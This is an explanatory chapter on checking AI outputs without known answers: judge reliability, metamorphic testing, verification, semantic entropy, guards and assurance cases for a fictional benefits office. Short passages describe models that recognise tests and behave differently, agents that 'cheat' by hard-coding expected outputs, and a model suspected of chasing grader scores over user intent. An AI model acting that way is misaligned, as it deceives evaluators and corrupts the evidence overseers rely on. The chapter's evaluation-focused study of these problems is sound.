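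Several studies found that judges are biased or react to irrelevant details. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Ho, Liu and colleagues asked 12 leading models to assess the methods in 1,099 real research proposals, and the models were persistently too optimistic. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (October 2026) reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts. Changing the judge can also reverse a study's conclusion. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested a patch meant to make language models safer. On some small models, the patch seemed to help or hurt depending on which judge graded the same responses, so the paper's main results use the majority vote of three judges.

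High agreement can also be misleading if the graders share a source. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) found that a model judge agreed with labels from a set of rules on 350 of 443 pairs, or 79 per cent. But the same language model had supplied the attributes the rules used, so the judge and the rules may have shared some mistakes.

### TASTE: judging research proposals

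Judging is much harder when even experts struggle to agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions that might motivate a project. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each question's proposals. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

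Before the discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair on which proposal was better 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Among judgements revised after the discussion and held with strong confidence, agreement was 68 per cent. Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, and only for pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimated human accuracy at 77 per cent. The estimate is based on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

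The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent of the labels. The others scored as low as about 41 per cent, and none was clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test can't rank most of them.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues therefore averaged over both orders, and anyone using a model to compare pairs should do the same. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite the rubric's instruction not to focus on that. Fable 5's accuracy was 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

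A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. By the reader's estimate, people spent around ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. This is a fair reason to doubt that the figures show the best either could do. But the result fits other evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

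Matching experts' preferences is also different from being right. Like the MYCIN team, TASTE accepts agreement with experts as its standard, so a model that noticed a flaw all the experts had missed would score lower. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on a related skill, taste in experimental research. When experiments give results quickly, those results are better evidence of good judgement than anyone's preferences. But many of the proposals in TASTE concern risks from future systems, and nobody can yet run the experiments that would show how good those proposals are.

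### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If the office knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the judge's pass rate with the formula that estimated the share of misstated claims from the share flagged. If the judge passes a share *s* of good letters, *f* of bad ones and *q* of all letters, the true share of good letters is

$$t = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose the judge passes 95 per cent of good letters and 40 per cent of bad ones, and passes 80 per cent of all letters. Then

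$$t = \frac{0.80-0.40}{0.95-0.40} \approx 0.73.$$

Of 1,000 letters, about 727 are good and 273 are bad. The judge passes 691 of the good ones and 109 of the bad ones, 800 in total. The correction gives a better estimate of the overall rate of good letters, but it can't be used to identify which 109 of the 800 passed letters are bad.

The formula assumes that the caseworkers' grades are right and that they graded enough letters to measure *s* and *f* well. If the 40 per cent comes from 50 bad letters, its 95 per cent range is roughly 26 to 54 per cent, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 64 to 78 per cent, even if the other figures are exact.

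The most doubtful assumption is that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new letters as on the graded sample. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) shows how much these rates can vary. Its system passes doubtful cases from one judge to another. Among these, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 25.8 per cent of the harmless ones. But it caught only 1 of 10 harmful responses that the system's own judge had confidently missed. Even with so few cases, chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

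The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose the office tries a second model whose mistakes sound more convincing, so the judge passes 60 per cent of its bad letters. If the judge again passes 80 per cent of all letters, the true share of good ones is (0.80 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60), or 57 per cent. The judge passes the same share of letters from both models, but the second writes many more bad ones. The office therefore needs a new human-graded sample for each model.

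An AI grader's scores especially need correction if a developer trained the model to score well with a similar grader, because training can teach a model to produce the kinds of bad output that the grader passes. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects something like this of GPT-6.2 Astra. He thinks it is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even where the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, but uncorrected scores from an AI grader could not refute it.

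### When the test of the judge is faulty

To measure a judge's errors, evaluators need bad outputs, and they often ask a language model to write them. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how this went wrong. Three judges chose between a right and a wrong answer about a text. One, GLM, chose correctly 96 per cent of the time in English but only 64 per cent in Turkish.

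The 32-point gap seemed reliable because the low Turkish score appeared with both 50 and 500 items, and GLM's training history was a possible explanation. When a different model wrote the wrong answers, GLM's accuracy rose to 100 per cent, which seemed to reveal an interaction between certain writers and judges.

Ballı then read the wrong answers and found that a setting meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts had also cut off one of the two writing models' answers after about two words. Of the shortened answers, 81 per cent were the beginnings of phrases such as "of course", and 12 per cent repeated the right answer word for word, which made the question impossible to answer. After Ballı corrected the setting, GLM chose correctly every time.

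In July 2026, Ballı set out to make 50 wrong sentences by changing the first number in each of 50 true ones. A deliberate fault left 20 of them unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20 and passed the other 30, at no cost. A freely written wrong answer can't be checked this way, because nobody knows what it should look like.

The contrast is a little less stark than it seems. The same comparison would have caught the 12 per cent of answers that were exact copies, and a word count would have exposed the rest. Ballı had noticed that the answers were very short, and used that to help explain GLM's weakness. Testing a judge with known alterations also has a limit, since a judge that catches every changed number may still miss an invented legal reason.

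The fault also distorted a real bias. Ballı showed the judges the same answer with and without a bullet point and asked which was more faithful. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version less than half the time for answers of one or two words, but 81 per cent of the time for answers of 16 words or more. GLM's preference for bullets fell from about 90 to 65 per cent as answers got longer. A correction based on short answers would therefore be wrong for long letters.

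Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before computing any statistics. If 30 per cent of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one faulty item. If 5 per cent are faulty, reading 20 gives only a 64 per cent chance, so a sample this small reliably reveals common faults but not occasional ones.

### Whose standards?

A rubric reflects someone's idea of a good output, so even judges that apply their rubrics perfectly can disagree. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges of harmful output on the same language model responses. Their overall agreement was about 0.23, measured by a version of kappa for several graders. StrongReject and a judge based on Claude agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.033. The differences were systematic because some judges check for content in listed categories of hazard,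 while StrongReject measures how far a response complies with the request.

A majority vote cancels random mistakes, but when judges use different definitions, it mostly reflects which definition more of them use. The study then kept only responses that either no judges or at least five called harmful. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the cases where the choice of definition matters.

At the invented office, a manager might favor short letters, a lawyer might favor letters that would survive an appeal, and a claimant might favor letters that say plainly what to do next. Each could write a sensible rubric, yet the same letter could pass one and fail another. The office should probably involve all three in writing the rubric and record who decided the priorities. Testing whether a model judge applies the final rubric as the caseworkers do is verification, while asking claimants whether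 the letters that pass are useful to them is validation.

Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, so a developer's instructions generally outrank a user's, and OpenAI's own rules outrank both. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise explains the values Anthropic wants the model to weigh.

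Such documents can settle some disputes about grading. If the office forbids its model to name informants and a claimant asks it to do so anyway, a grader can use a ranking of instructions to establish that refusing was right. Outsiders can also check the company's models against its published rules and criticise the rules themselves. But graders applying a ban on misleading people must still decide whether "approved" is misleading when the award is provisional, and two careful graders may differ. A company's rules also don't determine what the law requires in a decision letter. If the statute entitles claimants to full reasons, an 80-word letter that follows every instruction and every published rule can still be unlawful.

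## Checks that work without a known correct answer

The invented benefits office can't pay an investigator or a lawyer to examine every output, but it can check for properties that every correct output must have. For instance, no payment may be negative, and two identical claims should get the same flag. A failed check shows that something is wrong, but an output that passes may still be wrong in some other way. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a well-chosen check of this kind is complete but not sound, meaning that it accepts every correct output and some incorrect ones too.

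### Metamorphic testing

Suppose a program computes sines, and a tester doesn't know the sine of 1.234 to the precision required. Trigonometry still guarantees that

$$\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x,$$

so the tester can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234, which is about 1.908, and compare the results. If the programmer had mistakenly treated the angles as degrees, the outputs would be about 0.022 and 0.033, and the mismatch would reveal the fault. But a program that returned 0 for every input would pass, and so would one that always returned twice the right sine.

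T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced this method, metamorphic testing, in 1998. It relies on a metamorphic relation, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

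The fictional office could use one relation for each of its learned systems:

- Classifier: if two claims differ only in their reference number, they get the same flag.
- Clustering program: if someone adds an exact copy of an enquiry, the copy lands in the same group as the original.
- Language model: if a caseworker rewords a question without changing its meaning, the answer keeps its meaning too.

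A relation that sounds just as reasonable can be false. One example is that removing a few enquiries never changes how the program groups the rest. Suppose a program that always makes two groups is given the six enquiries at positions 1, 2, 5, 6, 20 and 21. It puts the four enquiries about jobs together. When the two about logging in are removed, it correctly splits those four into two pairs, and the test reports a fault that doesn't exist.

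Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests of 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models violated the relation in 18 per cent of tests, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether a text implied that a man was performing. It correctly answered that the text left this open, but when given a paraphrase, it answered that the text did imply it. Because the two answers conflict, a tester can tell that one is wrong without a label.

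The data sets did have labels, so Cho and colleagues could also count how often a relation held even though the model's first answer was wrong:

| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

(The shares are approximate and add up to 101 per cent.) The relations caught only about 10 of every 37 wrong first answers. A third of the tests that passed had a wrong first answer, usually because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones should make fewer errors, but the relations would still miss a mistake that a model repeats on both inputs.

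When the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 60 per cent were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 per cent depending on the relation and the task. Some false alarms occurred because another language model rewrote many of the inputs and sometimes changed their meaning. Others come from the relation itself. One of the 36 relations requires the answer to change when words in the input are replaced with their opposites. But a model that correctly judges a film review to be negative, whether it calls the film "short and dull" or "long and dull", would violate that relation.

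Even a real violation can be hard to act on. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, points out that a failed test of ordinary software can be traced to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a model's failure may lie in billions of trained parameters.

### What disagreement proves

Testers can also run several systems on the same input. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) describes this as N-version testing, in which another program that does the same job serves as a reference and any difference between the outputs counts as a failure.

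Disagreement between two classifiers puts a minimum on their errors. Let *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> be their error rates, and *e*<sub>12</sub> the share of items that both get wrong. With two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so the share of disagreements is

$$d = (e_1 - e_{12}) + (e_2 - e_{12}) = e_1 + e_2 - 2e_{12}.$$

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) gives the equivalent equation for agreement. Since *e*<sub>12</sub> can't be negative, *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> is at least *d*. If the classifiers disagree on 12 per cent of items, their error rates add up to at least 12 per cent, so at least one classifier has an error rate of 6 per cent or more. The bound also holds with more than two possible answers if each item has only one right answer, because at least one classifier must be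 wrong wherever they disagree.

If two classifiers at the office disagreed on 4,800 of its 40,000 claims, at least one of them would have made 2,400 or more errors. Without investigating any claimants, staff would then know that at least one classifier exceeds the office's 3 per cent limit on the 40,000 claims. They wouldn't know which one, and both could have made far more errors, since they might both be wrong on claims where they agree.

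The number of items each classifier flags is sometimes enough to show that at least one classifier falls below a minimum standard of accuracy. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) sets the standard at being right on more than half the items of each class, then checks whether any split of the items between the two classes would allow every classifier to meet it. Suppose one classifier flags 80 of 100 claims as misstated and another flags 20. The first clears only 20 claims, so it can be right about most of the correct claims only if fewer than 40 claims are correct, which means more than 60 are misstated. The second can catch most of the misstated claims only if fewer than 40 are misstated. Both conditions can't hold, so at least one classifier fails the standard. But if both had flagged the same 20 claims, the alarm would not go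 off, even if every flag was wrong.

### Why agreement proves much less

If two classifiers agree on everything, then *d* is 0 and they make the same errors, but they could make any number of errors and still satisfy the equation. Agreement is strong evidence of correctness only if the systems are unlikely to make the same mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 separately written versions of a program, more than one version failed on 1,255 of the million test inputs, and eight versions failed on two of those inputs.

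Language models have even more in common, including much of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

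Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Some of the shared "errors" may also be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong, which would make good models look especially alike. Neither explanation makes agreement more reassuring, because someone without an answer key can't tell a tempting mistake from a correct answer.

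The overlap was greater still on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. The weaker models' votes probably explain part of that gap, but the vote still often missed a right answer that one of the models had given.

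Reference programs have the same limitation. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (August 2026), Liang, Gan and colleagues studied tests that models write for programming contests. They ran each test input on a panel of several programs that a contest platform had accepted. When all the programs gave the same output, the researchers compared it with the output the model expected. They stress that a match "measures panel agreement, not semantic truth". The accepted programs may share a defect that the platform never found.

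Comparing programs was still useful for finding bad tests. One method of improving tests seemed to catch 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points more faulty programs when a single accepted program supplied the expected outputs. After Liang and colleagues removed every test on which another accepted program failed or disagreed, the change in faulty programs caught was between −1.5 and +2.2 points. Two doctoral students judged a sample of 300 rejected inputs and estimated that 94.4 per cent of rejected inputs broke the rules of the problem and 3.6 per cent were valid, so disagreement usually pointed to a bad test.

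### Proving properties of neural networks

Metamorphic tests and comparisons examine only the inputs that somebody runs. For some neural networks, software can prove that a property holds for every input in a region. The most common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For a network *f*, a particular input **x**<sup>0</sup> and a limit *ε* on how much each number in it may change,

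$$|x_i - x_i^0| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; f(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x}^0).$$

A verifier can't try every input in the region, so it calculates how high and how low each intermediate value can go. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, which clears a claim if its output *y* is positive:

$$y = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and the verifier can't yet rule out a negative output. This bound is too loose because it allows both terms to equal 1, which can't happen for any single *x*. The verifier splits the region at zero. For *x* from 0 to 1, the second term is always 0, so *y* is at least 0.5. The same reasoning applies to the other half, which proves that the output is never negative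 anywhere in the region.

Leading verifiers use the same strategy, called branch and bound, with tighter bounds that track how each value depends on the input. They stop when they prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the size of the network and the region.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far these tools have come. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks in the competition included:

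| Task | Parameters | Type of network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Fully connected |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Fully connected |
| Classifying small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | Vision transformer |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Convolutional, with shortcuts between layers |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | Convolutional |

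The largest figure is a little misleading, because some of the problems for that network involved changing only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were much harder to verify. The two in the table had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification feasible. The language model that writes the office's letters is far beyond what these methods can handle, and nobody has a formula that defines a good letter for the verifier to check.

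In a separate run on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to solve 5 per cent of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. Verifiers also make mistakes. One early entrant gave 955 wrong or unsupported results, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 and the winner gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is usually no such easy check for a proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check. Rounding is a further complication because many verifiers model the network with exact numbers, while the network itself runs on rounded ones.

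A proof that a network is robust doesn't show that its classifications are correct, because robustness only compares the network's outputs for similar inputs with each other. A network that labels every photograph "cat" is perfectly robust. If the office's classifier wrongly flags a claimant with an income of 300, a proof that it would flag her at any income from 290 to 310 shows only that it makes the same mistake throughout that range.

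Robustness can guarantee an error when the correct answer changes at a threshold. If the law treats claimants with incomes below and above 1,000 differently, a network that gives the same answer for every income from 995 to 1,005 must be wrong on one side of the limit.

Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test items that a network classifies correctly and on which it is proved to be robust. One network in the competition report classified 83.5 per cent of a set of small photographs correctly but had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent. Certified accuracy excludes robust mistakes, but calculating it requires reference labels.

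### Asking the same question several times

A language model that doesn't know an answer may give a different one each time. *Semantic entropy* measures this variation while ignoring differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. They ask the model the same question several times, usually ten.
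2. They group the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other.
3. They compute the entropy of the groups. If *p*<sub>*c*</sub> is the probability of group *c*, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

In a simpler version, *p*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of answers in the group. Suppose a caseworker asks the office's model how long claimants have to appeal. If all ten answers mean 30 days, the entropy is 0, even if the model words them differently. If five mean 30 days, three mean 60 and two mean 90, the entropy is about 1.03, and the caseworker should look up the rule.

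Semantic entropy targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that can change with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed. The researchers measured its success by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. It can raise false alarms when it groups answers too finely. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

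If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is 0, as it is when the model reliably gives the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help with these systematic errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated them from other errors by asking each question 15 more times and calling an error consistent if every answer had the same meaning. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting consistent ones.

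That gap follows largely from the definition, since the researchers selected the consistent errors for their lack of variation. More worryingly, in two families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, but consistent errors did not. If this continues in larger models, semantic entropy will detect a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

Long answers have a related problem. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower on invented claims that directly followed another invented claim than on the first invented claim. The experiment used small models, but the same effect is plausible in larger ones. Once a model has named a nonexistent law in a letter, its next sentence about that law may vary less in meaning between samples.

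A second model can help detect errors that one model makes consistently. A larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that the first model consistently got wrong. The 60 per cent overlap that Kim and colleagues found is not directly comparable, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. The second model is useful largely because it may be right where the first is wrong. Tan and colleagues improved detection by training a small classifier on the second model's internal activations as it read the first model's answers, though this training required answers already labelled right or wrong.

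### Guards that check each output

A runtime monitor, or guard, checks every output before it takes effect and blocks those that break a limit. The hypothetical office pays at most 600 a month, so a guard could stop any payment below 0 or above 600. When a clerk types an income of −300, the formula gives 750 and the guard stops the payment. But if the clerk types 30 when the claimant earns 300, the formula gives 585, which is within the limits, and the claimant receives 135 too much.

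A stricter guard could recalculate each payment from the file. This would catch faults in the entitlement program, but any guard is limited by the accuracy of its information, so this one would also use the income of 30 and approve the 585.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how a safety check in a self-driving car can fail when it relies on the same model as the system it checks. The car's perception system uses machine learning to build a model of the road and the objects on it from cameras and other sensors. Another part of the car uses that model to choose an action. A safety check, called a guard, can simulate the action in the same model and reject it if it would cause a collision. Engineers can build the guard by traditional methods and have high confidence in it, but if the perception system misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve driving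 into that pedestrian.

One solution is to give the guard its own, simpler source of information. Automatic emergency braking can use radar and a basic calculation of the car's motion, without recognising what is ahead. Engineers can provide strong assurance for this system within narrow operating conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But it may brake too hard or unnecessarily, and cause a rear-end collision.

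Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a third system between the main one and the emergency brake. If the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box, it may prepare to drive over it, and the emergency brake would stop the car abruptly. The third system could treat the object as a possible hazard and change lanes earlier. It also relies on machine learning, so it can't guarantee safety, but it can reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake. It helps most if it rarely makes the same mistakes as the main system, though Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the benefit of such diversity is hard to demonstrate in any particular case.

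An independent record of income, such as a monthly payroll report, would do for the office what the radar did. A guard that compared it with the clerk's entry would catch the 30. But the record must measure the income that the law requires the office to use. A guard that used averaged annual income, as Robodebt did, would block correct payments to people who had worked for only part of the year.

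## Building an assurance argument from different kinds of evidence

At the invented benefits office, a claim can pass through the classifier, a caseworker, the entitlement program and the language model before the claimant hears anything. Each step needs a different kind of check. The office could combine the results in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

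Bloomfield and Rushby describe an assurance case as made up of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings, such as "the program pays what the statute requires for the income on file". Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough, and it combines smaller claims into larger ones, up to a single claim about the whole system.

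Engineers begin by listing hazards, such as a wrong payment or a letter that makes someone miss an appeal deadline, and write requirements to prevent them. They then have four things to show:

- Validation: the requirements really do prevent the hazards in the place where people will use the system.
- Intent: the specification captures the requirements.
- Correctness, in a narrow sense: the implementation meets the specification.
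- Innocuity: anything in the implementation that the requirements didn't call for does no unacceptable harm.

A proof that the entitlement program is correct shows only that it meets its specification. Robodebt's averaging rule failed because the specification itself departed from the statute that the scheme was supposed to apply.

A good case also records the doubts about each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to argue against the case, and consider it strong only if no remaining doubt would overturn it. Someone has to answer each doubt with evidence or openly accept it as a risk.

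The four criteria supply different evidence for such a case:

| Criterion | Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | A proof, or a check of every allowed input | Every allowed input gives an output that satisfies the specification |
| Statistical | Errors counted on a random sample with reference labels | The error rate under the stated operating conditions is below a limit, with a stated confidence |
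| Structural | Stability, agreement with outside evidence, a trial in use | The groups recur in similar data and help with a stated task |
| Behavioural | Grades from people, or from a judge that people have checked | Graders using the same rubric would accept at least a given share of outputs on similar cases |

### The office's 10,000 claims

Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims, of which 100 misstate income. The classifier flags 590 claims, including 95 of the misstated ones, and staff resolve every flagged claim correctly. The other 5 misstated incomes go into the entitlement program. The office has proved the program's rules correct, but the program still computes 5 wrong entitlements because the incomes entered are wrong. The language model then writes 10,000 letters, of which 300 (3 per cent) misstate the decision.

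If *N* is the number of claims that go wrong in either way, then

$$300 \le N \le 5 + 300 = 305.$$

The total is 300 if all 5 claimants with wrong entitlements also get misleading letters, and 305 if none of them does. Adding the error counts gives an upper limit whether or not the errors are independent.

Proving the rules removes none of these errors, because the 5 entitlements are right for the incomes on file and the letters go wrong after the program has finished. But the proof keeps a third term, for errors in applying the rules, out of the sum. Without it, a bug that ignored the savings of 400 claimants could have raised the total to 705.

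A perfect classifier would remove at most 5 of the 305. The office would gain far more from a script that compares the sum, deadline and status in each letter with the recorded decision. If the script caught 80 per cent of the misstatements, 60 misleading letters would remain and at most 65 claims would go wrong. The total counts all errors equally, but an overpayment that a claimant has to repay a year later may hurt her more than a confusing letter, so the office should also report the two figures separately.

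The assumption about staff matters because if they accepted every flag, they would change the payments of up to 495 people who had reported their income correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely.

The limit of 305 also treats 5 and 300 as exact counts. In practice the office would estimate them from samples, and its assurance case might look like this:

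| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Upper limit per 10,000 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier misses few misstated incomes | It caught 95 of 100 in a test | The investigators who supplied the labels may share a mistake | 11 |
| Staff resolve flagged claims correctly | A second officer rechecked 60 at random and found no errors | The second officer could see the original decision | 30 |
| The program pays what the statute requires for the income on file | A proof, and a lawyer's comparison of the specification with the statute | The lawyer may have missed an exception | 0 |
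| Few letters misstate the decision | Caseworkers found 15 misstatements in 500 random letters | The supplier may change the model | 490 |
| The clustering program can't alter a decision | It has no permission to write to claim files | Managers may use its groups to move staff away from checking flags | 0 |

The limits for the classifier and the letters are the upper ends of 95 per cent ranges, so each has about a 2.5 per cent chance of being too low. The limit for staff comes from the 3/*n* rule, which gives a maximum error rate of 5 per cent after 60 cases without an error. This limit has a 5 per cent chance of being too low. The chance that at least one of the three limits is too low is at most about 10 per cent, so the office can claim with about 90 per cent confidence that no more than 531 claims in 10,000 go wrong.

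That is much weaker than 305, and it accounts only for sampling error, not for any of the doubts in the table. If the lawyer missed an exception, the 0 in the third row is wrong, no matter how careful the statistics were.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Behavioural evidence is also limited because recent language models often detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently than they would in use.

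Suppose the office's model recognises 90 per cent of test files as tests. It misstates the decision in 1 per cent of those letters and in 5 per cent of all others. The test then gives an error rate of

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 1.4\%.$$

If nothing in the real files looks like a test, the rate in use is 5 per cent, or 500 letters in 10,000 instead of the expected 140. Grading more test letters would make the 1.4 per cent estimate more precise, but no closer to 5.

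A model may also recognise a test and behave as it would otherwise, so recognition alone doesn't invalidate a result. The office can avoid the problem for its letters by grading a random sample of those it has already sent. This is a poor solution for an agent that might delete records, because collecting the evidence from real files would put those files at risk.

One practitioner whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed said that evaluators must check whether agents "cheat" by writing the expected outputs into a program instead of solving the task. Another found it hard to build benchmarks that a model had not already seen in training.

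### Shaw's credentials

The office could easily end up with separate figures for the same property from its requirements, the supplier's test and letters it has sent. Shaw's credentials keep these in one record. Each entry gives a property, its value, the confidence in that value and where the value came from.

Her example is latency, the delay before a system responds. The system must respond within 10 milliseconds 90 per cent of the time. A benchmark gives 8 ± 2 milliseconds, with high confidence. Observation gives 9 ± 5 milliseconds, with low confidence. Someone also judges, with medium confidence, that there are "risky interactions". Averaging the two measurements would hide the most useful information, that the system may miss its limit in some circumstances.

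For the letters, the office might record:

| Property | Value | Confidence | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters that misstate the decision | At most 1% | In every month | Requirement |
| Letters that misstate the decision | 1.4% | Low | Supplier's test |
| Letters that misstate the decision | 3% | High | Caseworkers' grades for 500 sent letters |
| Letters that misstate the decision | Worse for provisional awards | Medium | Caseworkers' judgement |

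The office can use the source to work out what to redo after a change. The 3 per cent figure goes out of date when there is a new version of the model, but not when the requirement changes.

Shaw also insists that developers must validate data as well as code. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. By her account, the company's first explanation was in essence that it had validated its code in February and released only data that night. A proof of the entitlement program would leave the same gap if the income limit were stored in a separate settings file that nobody checked.

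Credentials suit evidence of mixed quality, which is most of what the office has. But they don't include an argument that the entries justify using the system, so they seem more useful as material for an assurance case than as a replacement for one. Shaw also recommends reaching the necessary confidence at the lowest cost. This would require a catalogue comparing techniques by cost, coverage and rigour, which she leaves as an open problem.

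### Layers of defence

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to design the system so that its safety depends as little as possible on the AI. They put AI components behind simpler ones that engineers understand almost completely.

The proposed design for self-driving cars is modelled on nuclear power stations. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes when needed to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. The safety claim depends only on the shutdown system. Engineers need to show only that the limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, which is useful because shutdowns are disruptive and expensive. Modest evidence would likewise be enough for the proposed AI layer between a car's main system and its emergency brake.

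If a caseworker also read every letter, the number of misstatements getting past both checks would depend on how much their misses overlapped. Suppose the script and the caseworker would each catch 80 per cent of the 300 misstatements. If their misses are independent, 12 misstatements get past both. If the caseworker overlooks the same subtle errors as the script, 60 do. Without evidence about the overlap, the office cannot justify multiplying the two miss rates, and can claim only that at most 60 misstatements would get past both.

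Changing the task can be better than adding layers. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need sophisticated perception. The office could likewise have ordinary software insert the sum, the deadline and the status of the award, and let the model write only the explanation. The office would still have to check that the explanation doesn't contradict the inserted details.

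Much of this may be more than a benefits office needs. When failures don't immediately threaten lives, Bloomfield and Rushby think statistical testing could provide adequate assurance, especially if developers also choose training data carefully and check outputs while the system is in use.

### Four ways of establishing trust

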